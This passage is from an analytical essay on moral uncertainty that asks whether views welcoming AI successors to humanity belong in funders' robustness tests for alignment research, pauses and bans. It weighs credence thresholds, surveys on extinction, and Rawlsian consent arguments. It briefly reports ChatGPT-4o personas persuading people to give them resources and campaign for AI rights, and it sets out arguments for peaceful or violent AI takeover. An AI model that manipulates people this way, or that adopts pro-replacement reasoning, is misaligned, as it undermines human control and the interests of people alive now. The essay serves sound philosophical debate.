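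Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason, which an example about AI successors can illustrate. Suppose a donor has equal credence in an ordinary view and a pro-successor view. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a partisan project, worth 5 on the view that the argument supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the partisan project whichever way the argument goes.

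If the ordinary view is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so this policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same is true if the pro-successor view is true. Always choosing the compromise would be worth 4 in either case, so the donor's policy is worse by both views' standards. Gustafsson shows that other rules that avoid comparing stakes have a similar problem, including the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right.

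Newberry and Ord propose imagining a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its credence. At 5% credence, the any-successor view would have five seats in a hundred. The delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small group. The five delegates might agree to support alignment research in return for a promise that no pause will be permanent. This approach is good at finding packages that most views can accept, but it is hard to know what imaginary delegates would agree to. Newberry and Ord admit that their proposal leaves a lot unspecified and can produce circular rankings of its own.

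### Working out the weight

MacAskill and his co-authors argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, at least when they can compare what is at stake on different views. To evaluate an option, a person multiplies its value according to each moral view by her credence in that view and adds up the results. They call this total the option's expected choiceworthiness, and the best option is the one with the highest total.

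One of their arguments concerns Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She doubts that chickens are persons, but can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before ordering. People who wonder whether an AI civilisation would have any value are often in the same position, because they may not know whether they doubt that AI systems would have experiences or that those experiences would matter.

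Suppose that an intervention gains 1 unit of value if ordinary views are right and loses *k* units if the pro-successor view is right, and that the pro-successor view has credence *p*. The expected value is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *k* = 1 − *p*(1 + *k*).

The intervention passes if its expected value is above zero, which happens when *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain (*k* = 9), the cut-off is 10%. At a credence of 5% the expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and at 20% it is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.

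| Loss if the pro-successor view is right (*k*) | Cut-off for *p* | Expected value at *p* = 5% | Expected value at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 9 | 10% | +0.5 | −1 |
| 99 | 1% | −4 | −19 |

A test that requires 90% credence in favour gives the same answer as a weighted rule with *k* set at 9, except when credence in the opposing view is exactly 10%. A funder who uses that threshold acts as if the stakes were nine times as high on the opposing view, for every view and every project. A simple majority corresponds to a *k* of 1. As *k* grows, the opposing credence needed to block an intervention approaches zero, so a view on which the intervention is infinitely bad has a veto even under the weighted rule.

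Only the views that oppose an intervention count towards *p*, and these differ from one intervention to another. A donor might have 2% credence in the any-successor view, 6% in the worthy-successor view, 4% in the voluntary-replacement view and 3% in the handover view. Her total credence in pro-successor views is 15%, but if she thinks that only the any-successor view opposes alignment research, *p* is 2% for that research, and it passes easily when *k* is 9. The any-successor, worthy-successor and handover views all oppose a permanent ban on advanced AI, so *p* is at least 11% for the ban, and it fails.

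MacAskill and his co-authors apply similar arithmetic to the philosopher Peter Singer's claim that failing to give to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that much money, and the authors think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one in ten chance of saving the child. They are much less sure at one in a hundred. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong, though perhaps less than a hundred times as bad. They conclude that someone with at least 10% credence in Singer's claim should give, and that someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

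The example shows how a person might estimate *k* by varying a case until her judgement changes. It works because people on both sides of the argument value a child's life and have some idea of what $3,200 is worth.

### Comparing what is at stake

The easiest views to compare are those that agree on everything except who counts. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of two utilitarian views, one that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. A human life presumably has the same value on both. In the same way, we can compare a utilitarian who cares only about people now alive with one who also cares about future AI minds.

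The alignment research in the earlier example lowered the chance that AI systems kill everyone by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. Suppose that the AI civilisation would contain 80 billion more good lives than a human future would. On the view that counts AI minds, the research prevents 800 million of these lives in expectation and saves 80 million human ones. The net loss is 720 million lives, nine times the gain on the view that counts only living people, so *k* is 9.

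If the AI civilisation contained 10²³ extra lives (Bostrom's figure for a civilisation spread across space), *k* would be more than 12 trillion, and a credence of one in a trillion would be enough to turn the donor against alignment research. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the weighted rule because theories with very high stakes can dominate decisions in this way, and proposes alternatives. MacAskill and his co-authors answer that uncertainty about facts leads to the same difficulty, for example when someone thinks there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either.

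With AI successors, however, some views that favor a human future also have enormous stakes. A total utilitarian who expects a human future to be better than an AI one counts just as many lives. If a donor gives that view 30% credence and the pro-successor view 1%, and the difference in value between the two futures is equally large on both views, alignment research passes comfortably. Her concern for people alive today then has almost no effect on the total. The result depends almost entirely on which future would contain more value, which Barnett and his critics dispute.

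Other comparisons are much harder. Some supporters of effective accelerationism value the spread of intelligence itself, while a rights-based view forbids killing people who have not consented. No third thing has an agreed value on both views. MacAskill and his co-authors point out that multiplying all of a theory's values by ten changes none of its recommendations, so one can't tell from the recommendations alone how large its units are. Gustafsson compares these units to currencies, and in his view having some credence in two theories doesn't commit anyone to a particular exchange rate between them.

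Tarsney (2018) argues in *Intertheoretic value comparison* that precise comparisons are often possible within a class of theories that share principles, and that although comparisons seem to fail between very different theories, this is no general argument against hedging. If he is right, *k* is reasonably clear for utilitarians who welcome AI successors, but it may not exist for effective accelerationists.

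The choice of a common unit can decide the result by itself. Average utilitarians, unlike total utilitarians, want the highest average wellbeing. If the two theories have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, the total view dominates almost every real decision about population, because the real world has billions of people. If they have equal stakes in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view dominates. Similarly, someone comparing views on AI successors may get a *k* in the trillions by assuming that one human life has the same value on both views, or a *k* near 1 by assuming that the best possible future does.

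For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and his co-authors propose adjusting the scales to give each theory equal influence. They equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's values are spread over the available options. When the only options are to fund a project or not, this makes *k* equal to 1, and the weight turns back into a simple majority vote. Oddly, a pro-successor view with clearly enormous stakes could then block alignment research at a credence far below 1%, while one too vague to compare with anything else would need more than 50%.

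Averaging over several possible values of *k* doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a donor thinks *k* is equally likely to be 1 or 99. If she fixes the gain on ordinary views at 1 unit, the average loss on the pro-successor view is 50 units and the cut-off is about 2%. If she instead fixes the loss at 1 unit, the gain is either 1 or 1/99, which averages about 0.51 units, and the cut-off is about 34%. She has no obvious reason to prefer one method to the other.

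In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins proposes a way to avoid the comparison. A person would ask how much she desires an option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. For example, a donor can ask how much she wants to stop alignment research, supposing the any-successor view is correct. She may well be able to answer, and because the desires are all hers, they are easier to compare in common units. But if she finds the view repellent, she may be unable to imagine caring about the loss as much as its supporters do, and her estimate of *k* would then be too low.

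### Publishing the result both ways

One compromise is to run the test twice, once with pro-successor views and once without them, and publish both results. This is easy to do and more honest than leaving the views out without saying so. A funder can then see which interventions' results depend on the dispute. Preventing engineered pandemics and preventing a permanent human dictatorship remain positive under all four pro-successor views, so a funder can support them without deciding what to think about AI successors, provided they also pass under the other views in the test. Alignment research, a long pause and the off switch pass under some of the four and fail under others.

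Publishing separate results for each kind of pro-successor view would help. A single combined result would count both alignment research and a permanent ban as failures, even though the ban fails on more of the views.

*Moral uncertainty and public justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes being unsure about morality from having to deal with people who reach different conclusions. Publishing two results is a good response to disagreement, because a reader who is certain that humanity's replacement would be terrible can use the result that leaves out pro-successor views, and a committed supporter of AI successors can use the other. But a funder who gives the any-successor view 5% credence learns only that alignment research passes if she ignores the view and fails if she gives it a veto, which doesn't settle what she should do at 5%.

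The funder would learn more from a published cut-off. A report could state that alignment research passes for anyone whose credence in the any-successor view is below 10% if *k* is 9, or below 1% if *k* is 99. Readers could then apply their own credence and see how much the result depends on the stakes. If the funder's credence is 5%, the work passes as long as the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain. She would still have to decide whether the actual ratio is above or below 19, and for some versions of the view that question may have no answer.

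Publishing results both with and without pro-successor views doesn't remove the need for an admission rule. Other views are disputed too, and a report would need 1,024 versions to cover every combination of including or excluding ten of them. Its writers still have to decide which views deserve separate results and which they can leave out altogether, like the imaginary objection to bed nets.

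## Excluding the view as implausible

Evaluators can leave the imaginary objection to bed nets out of a robustness test because nobody has any reason to believe it. Some critics think they can leave out pro-successor views too. These critics accept that some people hold such views, but point out that some people also believe the Earth is flat, and mapmakers don't take that belief into account. They argue that a moral view needs a reasonable chance of being true before it has to be included in a test, and that a view that welcomes the end of humanity has almost none.

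### When a conclusion counts against its premises

People often reject a moral theory because of what it implies. If an elegant theory required us to torture children, we would reject the theory rather than change our minds about torture. To a critic of successionism, an argument that welcomes the end of humanity has just as clearly gone wrong somewhere.

Dismissing Shiller's conclusion that humanity ought to make way requires substantial doubt about his premises. Suppose the conclusion follows from his four main premises, which concern artificial minds, human faults, duties to future generations and finite resources, and treat those premises as independent. Someone with 90% credence in each premise has 66% credence that all four are true, and should be at least 66% confident in the conclusion. Someone with only 1% credence in the conclusion can have at most 1% credence that all four premises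 are true. If she keeps 90% credence in three of them, she can give the fourth at most about 1.4%.

That is very little confidence to have in any of the four premises. Three of them are largely about minds, engineering and resources, and horror at the conclusion is not evidence about what engineers can build. The critic therefore has to doubt mainly the moral premise. She might accept a duty to benefit future generations but limit it to futures that still have people in them. Shiller would call the limit arbitrary, but the critic could answer that she is more confident in it than in his principle.

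How confidently someone can exclude the view as implausible depends on the version. A version that accepts killing eight billion people conflicts with one of the firmest moral judgements anyone has. Shiller's proposal, in which nobody dies early and anyone who wants human children can have them, is strange but much less horrifying.

If welcoming humanity's replacement in some circumstances is enough to disqualify a view, the test must also exclude total utilitarianism, which few people looking for robust interventions want to leave out. They could reasonably reply that other arguments for total utilitarianism make up for this implication. But then a terrible implication lowers a theory's credence without being enough on its own to rule the theory out.

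### The plastic forest

In 2026, a critic of successionism used a parable to suggest that something is wrong with these arguments even when nobody can find the faulty premise. A stranger meets you in a forest and offers to replace it with a much more forest-like one, made of plastic plants and drones. You say you like real plants. When the stranger asks why, you say they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all this and more, and calls you backward for refusing.

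The critic thinks you are right to refuse, because you can't list everything that makes a forest worth having. A forest built from your list would have more of whatever was on it and perhaps nothing else. Happiness and love are even harder to define. The critic adds that scientific-sounding definitions of value go wrong at the extremes. Defining value as complexity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce a thing, would make random noise the most valuable thing, and defining it as entropy, a measure of disorder, would make a thin cloud of gas the best universe.

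One reader objected that plastic obviously makes a forest worse, so the stranger's offer was never serious. The reader added that real forests could be much better than they are, pointing out that loggers have cut 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast and that an invasive fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader imagined a forest of enormous trees with natural handholds for climbing, some bearing peaches, with glowing mushrooms for light at night and no ticks or mosquitoes. Another reader thought the stranger was right.

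A forest can be improved, so the difficulty of listing what we value doesn't show that every replacement is a loss. But most of the reader's improvements benefit human visitors, who climb the trees and eat the peaches. A world without humans would have to be better by some other standard. The reader also wouldn't replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value. Someone who felt the same way about minds would want AI systems to exist alongside people.

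The parable works best against views that reduce value to a single quality. The any-successor view does this if capability is its only requirement for a successor. Alexander's conditions, that successors should be conscious individuals who care about art and philosophy, are more like the reader's forest than the stranger's. Whether Faggella reduces value to a single quality is disputed. The critic mocks him for inventing a word, "potentia", for what he wants more of, but a sympathetic reader took it to mean a richer variety of life that still respects individual people.

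The reader with the peach trees also asked what follows if people come to feel differently. Suppose that in fifty years you know an AI so compassionate and intelligent that you would rather leave the future to it than have children. If you expect to believe this then, and to be right, why not believe it now? The condition about being right matters because expecting to change your mind is evidence for the new view only if good reasons will cause the change. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some personas of the chatbot ChatGPT-4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and that later systems will be better at it.

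### What people find bad about extinction

The appeal to intuition would be stronger if nearly everyone shared it. But in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of the 183 Americans they surveyed thought human extinction would be bad.

The experiments adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% deaths or between 80% and 100%. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims should choose the first difference, because it involves far more deaths, while someone who thinks mainly of humanity's future should choose the second, because the surviving 20% could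 rebuild.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a short text reminding participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and much happier future if humanity survived. The table shows the share of participants who chose the step from 80% to 100%, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

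| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

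The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, split across the five versions. There were 196 students and only 71 people devoted to existential risk. Every altered version raised the public's figures, although the rise for sterility in the American sample was not statistically significant.

In the original version, roughly four in five members of the public thought the step to 80% deaths was greater than the step to 100%, even though the step to 100% would end humanity for good. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate suffering and neglect the long term. They also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the original answers may not be people's considered views.

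These results count partly against pro-successor views and partly in their favor. People clearly hate the idea of everyone being killed, which is a reason to reject any view that would tolerate it. But they object mostly to the deaths, and a peaceful replacement involves none. When they do attach great importance to the future, it is largely because they have been told it will be wonderful, and Shiller thinks an artificial future could be wonderful too. None of the versions mentioned successors. In the one about a happy future, participants even read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which Danaher's artificial offspring would preserve.

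More recent surveys found that the intuition is common but far from universal. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample (143 to 251 people each) about extinction in the next hundred years. Between 66% and 70% called it bad, 6% to 10% called it good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered, which counts against a peaceful replacement. But one of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was that all human progress would be lost, and some kinds of AI successor might continue that progress.

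The closest thing to a poll about replacement by AI is a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 American adults, described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026). In it, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. This is evidence that the handover view is unpopular, but it is less clear that it bears on whether the view is true, since people can dislike living under AI rule without having any opinion about who should run distant galaxies.

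Intuition also supports part of the case for successors. Caviola (2022) reports in *Population ethical intuitions* that people think it good to create new happy people, and that their preference for greater total welfare grew stronger when they reflected. These findings would strongly support Shiller and Barnett if they extended to AIs, but the question was about people. The same research also gives reason to be wary of relying on intuition at all, because participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare.

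### Explaining the belief away

A debunking argument tries to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. Kulveit offers one against successionism. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in disaster but build it anyway, which is painful because almost everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. Kulveit's other explanations for the belief are sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the long-standing assumption that new technology makes life better.

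An idea that relieved all this distress at once would be likely to spread. One such idea is that AI systems are humanity's children and will inherit the world by a law of history, so the people building them are heroes and there is nothing to mourn. Kulveit thinks people can arrive at such ideas without inventing them on purpose, by recombining old ones such as human cruelty, the campaign against racism and the march of progress, and that the combinations that ease the distress catch on. He expects the pressure to adopt them to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as more powerful systems approach.

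This is a believable account of why the view might spread in San Francisco, but the same distress can lead people to other beliefs. Kulveit himself lists some, including that responsible people had better build AI first and that the risk is small, and says that successionism is a less common response. So the distress can't fully explain why a particular person becomes a successionist. The account also fits some cases badly. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when robots could barely cross a room, and Shiller reached his conclusion from premises about wellbeing and future generations. Comparing AI developers with people who share their philosophical opinions but have no part in building AI would make the account easier to test.

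Even a completely successful debunking would not show that the view is false. Suppose you have 3% credence in the any-successor view, and then learn that 5% of AI developers hold it. If you think 5% of them would hold it whether or not it was true, the news is not evidence either way, and your credence stays at 3%. Kulveit thinks the view is false and dangerous, but he says his account is about why it spreads, and he lists his objections separately.

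One commenter complained that it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Such an essay is possible because people who believe they are saving the world from AI also have a flattering story about themselves. Kulveit replied that he had notes for one.

Attachment to the human species is at least as easy to explain away. Natural selection favours animals that care about their offspring and their group, so it would have given humans this attachment whether or not they matter more than other minds. Intelligent octopuses would have evolved to be just as attached to their own species. If an origin like this discredits a belief, it discredits the feeling that humanity must continue, which the argument from intuition relies on.

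The judgement that killing everyone would be wrong is harder to debunk, because it doesn't rest only on loyalty to our own species. Most people would also object to exterminating a peaceful race of aliens. So debunking on both sides weakens the case against a peaceful takeover, but only slightly weakens the case against a violent one.

### Engineers as moral witnesses

Sutton and Moravec's view that succession would be good is not expert testimony. They know far more about intelligent machines than most people do, but that knowledge gives them no special insight into whether it matters if humanity survives.

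Technical knowledge is still relevant to some of the premises. Sutton's forecast that succession is inevitable depends partly on how fast AI will improve, which he is well placed to judge. A funder could take his technical predictions seriously and give his moral conclusion no more weight than anyone else's. She would have to apply the same standard to AI safety researchers, most of whom are not moral philosophers either. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, people devoted to reducing existential risk were by far the most likely to think extinction uniquely bad, but they may have chosen that work because they already held this view.

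The objection does nothing against Shiller, who is a philosopher. To reject his view, a critic has to find fault with his reasoning.

The people who hold pro-successor views may also have influenced each other, in which case their number is a poor guide to how much evidence their agreement provides. Suppose you start with 0.1% credence in the view, and one thoughtful person's endorsement would double the odds that it is true. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise your credence to about 51%. If nine of the ten people had picked up the view from the tenth, the odds would only double, and your credence would rise to 0.2%.

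The real case is somewhere in between, but probably nearer to copying. Vox describes people gathering at Faggella's events to discuss the idea, and many others have taken up Moravec's comparison with children. The hundreds of colleagues Critch spoke with all belong to one profession. Chatbots may soon add to the problem. Kulveit thinks AI systems already spread mild versions of successionist ideas, such as talk of partnership and cosmic evolution, so a chatbot's agreement with the view isn't independent evidence for it.

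Counting how many people hold a view is a bad way to set a credence here, in either direction. Billions of people take it for granted that humanity should continue, but hardly any of them worked the question out independently, and all of them, being human, have a stake in the answer. The arguments from humility cover what to do when thoughtful people still disagree.

### Preferring one's own kind

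Nina Panickssery, a writer who often argues against successionism, agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She objects to successionism simply because she prefers her own kind. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her family to replace them with smarter and kinder people, and she feels much the same about humanity. She would understand wanting AI systems to carry on if extinction were nearly inevitable, but she rejects the idea that people should choose to be replaced because the replacements would be better.

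If she is right, Shiller's argument fails because of its moral premise, which requires people to benefit whoever comes next without favouring their own. One can then reject the argument without denying that AI systems could be conscious, happy and good.

A mild preference for one's own kind is not enough, however. In the earlier example of alignment research, one human life would have to outweigh ten AI lives if the AI civilisation contained 80 billion extra lives, and more than 12 trillion if it contained 10²³. A more natural reading is that Panickssery denies that people have any duty to create strangers, however many, at the expense of their own kind.

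It isn't obvious who belongs to one's own kind. Panickssery is content that apes evolved into humans, because each generation came from the last and there was no moment when one group replaced another. She contrasts this with an imaginary history in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She thinks AI successors would be like the llamas. Yet she thinks she might accept editing herself, one gene at a time, into her distant descendant, if she could endorse each step. She might even accept a perfect simulation in which her uploaded family evolved very quickly.

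So she seems to care more about an unbroken line of descent than about human bodies. Many of the technologists Torres describes would agree, since they object to newly built AI but want to become posthuman themselves. Other people don't care about descent at all. One reader of the forest parable felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, and expected neither to be much like people today.

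The most serious reply is that people have defended racism in the same way. A racist can also say that he prefers his own kind, that the preference is natural and that most people around him share it. Page's word "specieist" relies on this comparison, and Kulveit says successionism gets its persuasive force from the campaign against racism. One of Panickssery's readers made a similar point about natural feelings in general, writing that he had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him and worked hard to ignore it.

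The reply shows that a preference isn't justified just because it is natural. But not every kind of partiality is like racism. It is fine for parents to spend their money on their own children, but wrong for a judge to favour hers in court. Racism is so objectionable largely because it harms people who already exist and have claims of their own. If people decline to build AI successors, those successors never exist to be harmed, so partiality is a good reason for people not to create their own replacements. The comparison with racism will be much stronger if conscious AI systems exist and humans deny them basic protections out of loyalty to the species, and partiality will then be a poor excuse for mistreating them.

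Many people who oppose AI successors may do so because they doubt that AIs could be sentient. Psychologists who asked about digital humans found that people cared about them much less than about animals, but mainly because of this doubt rather than because the minds were digital. If people lost that doubt, some might stop opposing AI successors.

Panickssery also doesn't claim that everyone is morally bound to prefer humans. She wouldn't expect you to prefer her family to yours, and she relies on most people sharing her preference for humans. By her own argument, an AI developer who doesn't share it has made no mistake. Her position gives most people a reason to resist replacement, but someone unsure which moral view is correct can't use it to show that the developer's view is false.

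### Setting a cut-off

These arguments leave the any-successor view with very little credence, because it permits mass killing and requires only that the successor be capable. They count much less against the voluntary-replacement view, and none of them justifies giving either view zero credence.

If a test weights views by credence, a low credence already limits a view's influence. Implausible views need to be excluded only if the test rejects any intervention that is bad according to even one view. An obvious rule for such a test is to include only views with a credence above some minimum, such as 1% or 5%.

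People who work on AI safety should be uneasy about excluding moral views that fall below a minimum probability. Many of them argue that a 1% chance of catastrophe is far too high to ignore, so they can't dismiss a moral view just because it has only a 1% chance of being right. They could argue that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts, or that the stakes are lower on the pro-successor view. Those arguments deserve consideration, but applying a minimum probability alone skips them.

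Like My Favourite Theory, the rule depends on how finely one divides the views, which is a problem for ordinary views too. The donor in the earlier example had 2% credence in the any-successor view, 6% in the worthy-successor view, 4% in the voluntary-replacement view and 3% in the handover view. With a 5% minimum, only the worthy-successor view counts. If she treats all four as one family with 15%, they all count, and if she splits the worthy-successor view into three versions with 2% each, none of them do.

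She could avoid this by adding up the credence of all the views that oppose an intervention, however she divides them, and ignoring the opposition if the total is too small. That works, but it replaces the admission rule with the 90% test at a different threshold, under which no view has a veto.

It is also hard to say what a minimum credence should be based on. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about a different cut-off, which was how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% in a group that first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. A funder who picks a minimum credence by intuition has no better grounds for choosing 1% over 2%.

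Some arbitrariness in the threshold is tolerable. Countries set a voting age of 18, even though people don't suddenly mature at that age, because an arbitrary line is better than letting small children vote. A minimum credence of one in a million would exclude the objection to bed nets without anyone having to defend the exact figure. It wouldn't help with pro-successor views, because many careful people would give some of them a credence of a few per cent, and at that level a small change in the threshold determines whether a view counts.

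A funder who still wants a minimum credence should at least choose it before she knows which interventions will pass, and apply it to every view. If she has 2% credence in the any-successor view and sets the minimum at 3% after seeing that this lets alignment research pass, the test result will only reflect what she had already decided.

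## Excluding the view because people have not consented to be replaced

A court may refuse to hear a confession that the police obtained by torture, even if every word of it is true. A critic could keep pro-successor views out of a robustness test on similar grounds. This argument doesn't depend on how likely the views are to be true, so it avoids the difficulty of choosing a minimum credence. The objection is that nobody should use such a view to help decide what happens to people who never agreed to it. In premises, the argument runs:

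1. A test that guides action affecting everyone must be justifiable to the people affected.
2. Nobody can justify to those people a view that permits ending their lives without their consent.
3. Such a view therefore has no standing in the test.

The first premise comes from a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that the tradition's supporters see people as free and equal, with no natural authority over each other. They conclude that anyone who claims authority over others must use rules that those others could in some sense accept.

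A critic can support the second premise with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Scanlon thinks that right and wrong depend on which rules nobody could reasonably reject, if everyone were looking for rules to agree on freely and with full information. He asks what people could reasonably reject, rather than what they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might willingly bear a severe hardship for the greater good that others could reasonably refuse. On Scanlon's account, the researcher at Faggella's symposium who was content for humans not to survive may give up his own future, but his willingness doesn't give his neighbours a reason to give up theirs.

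Scanlon doesn't limit this protection to humans. He suggests that people owe justification to a being if it has a point of view and its life can go better or worse in ways comparable to ours, though he leaves open whether more is necessary. A conscious AI might well qualify, so the argument need not be speciesist. But an AI that hasn't been built has no point of view yet, so nobody owes it a justification for not building it.

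There is a gap between the premises, because applying a robustness test doesn't kill anyone. If alignment research fails the test because of the any-successor view, a funder keeps her money, which the public had no right to. But her reason for keeping it may still matter. Suppose a city council decides not to put fire alarms in a block of flats. The tenants could accept this if a hospital needed the money more, but no one could expect them to accept it on the grounds that a fire would clear the site for a better building.

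### Harsanyi on malicious preferences

In his chapter of the same book, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi says that a society should try to give its members what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Even then, he leaves out wants that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however strongly people feel them. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The hostile part of the spiteful person's personality "has no claim for a hearing", although he still belongs to the moral community.

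Most people with pro-successor views would pass this filter. Shiller wants future creatures to have better lives, and nothing in his argument suggests that he dislikes humans. Some of the colleagues who told Critch that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive may have been expressing resentment, but others may have meant it as a sober judgement. Harsanyi offers no general way to tell which wishes are legitimate, and says in a footnote that a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

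The precedent also concerns wishes rather than moral theories. A moral theory is a claim about how to weigh wishes, and it can be true or false. A funder who ignores one might therefore overlook a truth about what is right, a risk Harsanyi doesn't take when he ignores a sadist's wish to hurt someone. His rule is more useful to a funder who wants projects that her colleagues and AI developers will support, because she is then counting what people want and can decline to count spite.

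Sen and Williams discuss a closer parallel in their introduction. Mr A would rather not read a certain book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. His second wish is stronger, but it need not carry more moral weight, because what B reads is her own business. An AI developer who wants AI to replace humanity likewise has a wish about other people's lives, in this case those of eight billion people.

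However, the wish that other people keep having human descendants forever is also a wish about other people's lives, so a funder who discounted the developer's wish would have to discount this one too. Each person's wish to go on living would still count in full, which is a reason to prevent a violent takeover but not to preserve the species.

### Rawls on unreasonable doctrines

The political philosopher John Rawls wrote about whole moral and religious doctrines, so his work bears more directly on which moral theories to admit. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) considers how people with irreconcilable beliefs can share a democracy. He proposes that they argue about the most basic political questions by appealing to what is politically reasonable, not to the whole truth as they see it. Under his criterion of reciprocity, anyone who proposes terms for living together must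 think that others could reasonably accept those terms as free and equal citizens, without domination or manipulation. One of his examples is Michael Servetus, a sixteenth-century theologian whom Calvin wanted to burn at the stake. Servetus could understand Calvin's reasons, but Calvin could not reasonably expect him to accept them.

Rawls counts a doctrine as unreasonable if it cannot support a democracy with equal basic liberties for everyone. His examples include the divine right of kings and many fundamentalist religious doctrines. Their supporters may insist that the truth overrides what is politically reasonable. Rawls doesn't try to prove them wrong. He writes, "We simply say that such a doctrine is politically unreasonable." Someone who would let AI systems kill everybody for the sake of better minds is asking people who reject that view to die for it, as Calvin asked of Servetus.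 Rawls could dismiss the view without deciding whether it is true.

Rawls counts a doctrine as reasonable if it does not override other people's political rights, whatever it values most. A religious person may believe that salvation matters far more than anything in politics, and her doctrine is still reasonable if it respects those rights. Similarly, someone could believe that an AI civilisation would be vastly better than a human one, and also that nobody may impose it on people who refuse. Shiller, who rejects forced replacement, could pass Rawls's test while holding that humanity ought to let AI replace it.

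Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* discusses the philosopher Jonathan Quong's argument that unreasonable doctrines carry no weight in justifying political decisions, although the people who hold them keep the usual rights of citizens. Matt Sleat, one of Quong's critics, agrees that people dividing a cake fairly can ignore someone who wants all of it, but he doubts that this makes it legitimate to coerce that person. His doubt matters less for a robustness test, because leaving a view out of the test coerces nobody.

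Excluding the view may still have a drawback. Pennanen cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warns that people with fairly moderate opinions can become more extreme when they discuss those opinions only with each other. The guests at Faggella's invitation-only symposium may have even less reason to talk to their critics if published tests treat their views as not worth discussing.

### Attempts to settle the matter politically

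Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it should be a crime, like cloning humans, to build machines that are superior to people and care about their own wants instead of ours. He said this in autumn 2023, when the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed him for Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The article quotes Sutton as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding could go on "without meat humans". According to the transcript, which Lovely published as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio was afraid that someone would build such machines, and he said that Page's and Sutton's arguments gave him "the creeps".

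When Lovely asked what the crime would be, Bengio said it would be to bring about, or work towards, AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self interest by design". Page and Sutton could therefore still say what they think. The words "by design" also make the proposal an odd fit for the consent argument. It would forbid Faggella's worthy successor even if everyone on Earth had agreed to it, but a company that built an AI as a tool and then lost control of it might not have broken the law.

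Such a law would not show which views belong in a robustness test. Philosophers in countries that ban human cloning can still discuss whether cloning is wrong, and legislators may want to hear them before deciding whether to keep the ban.

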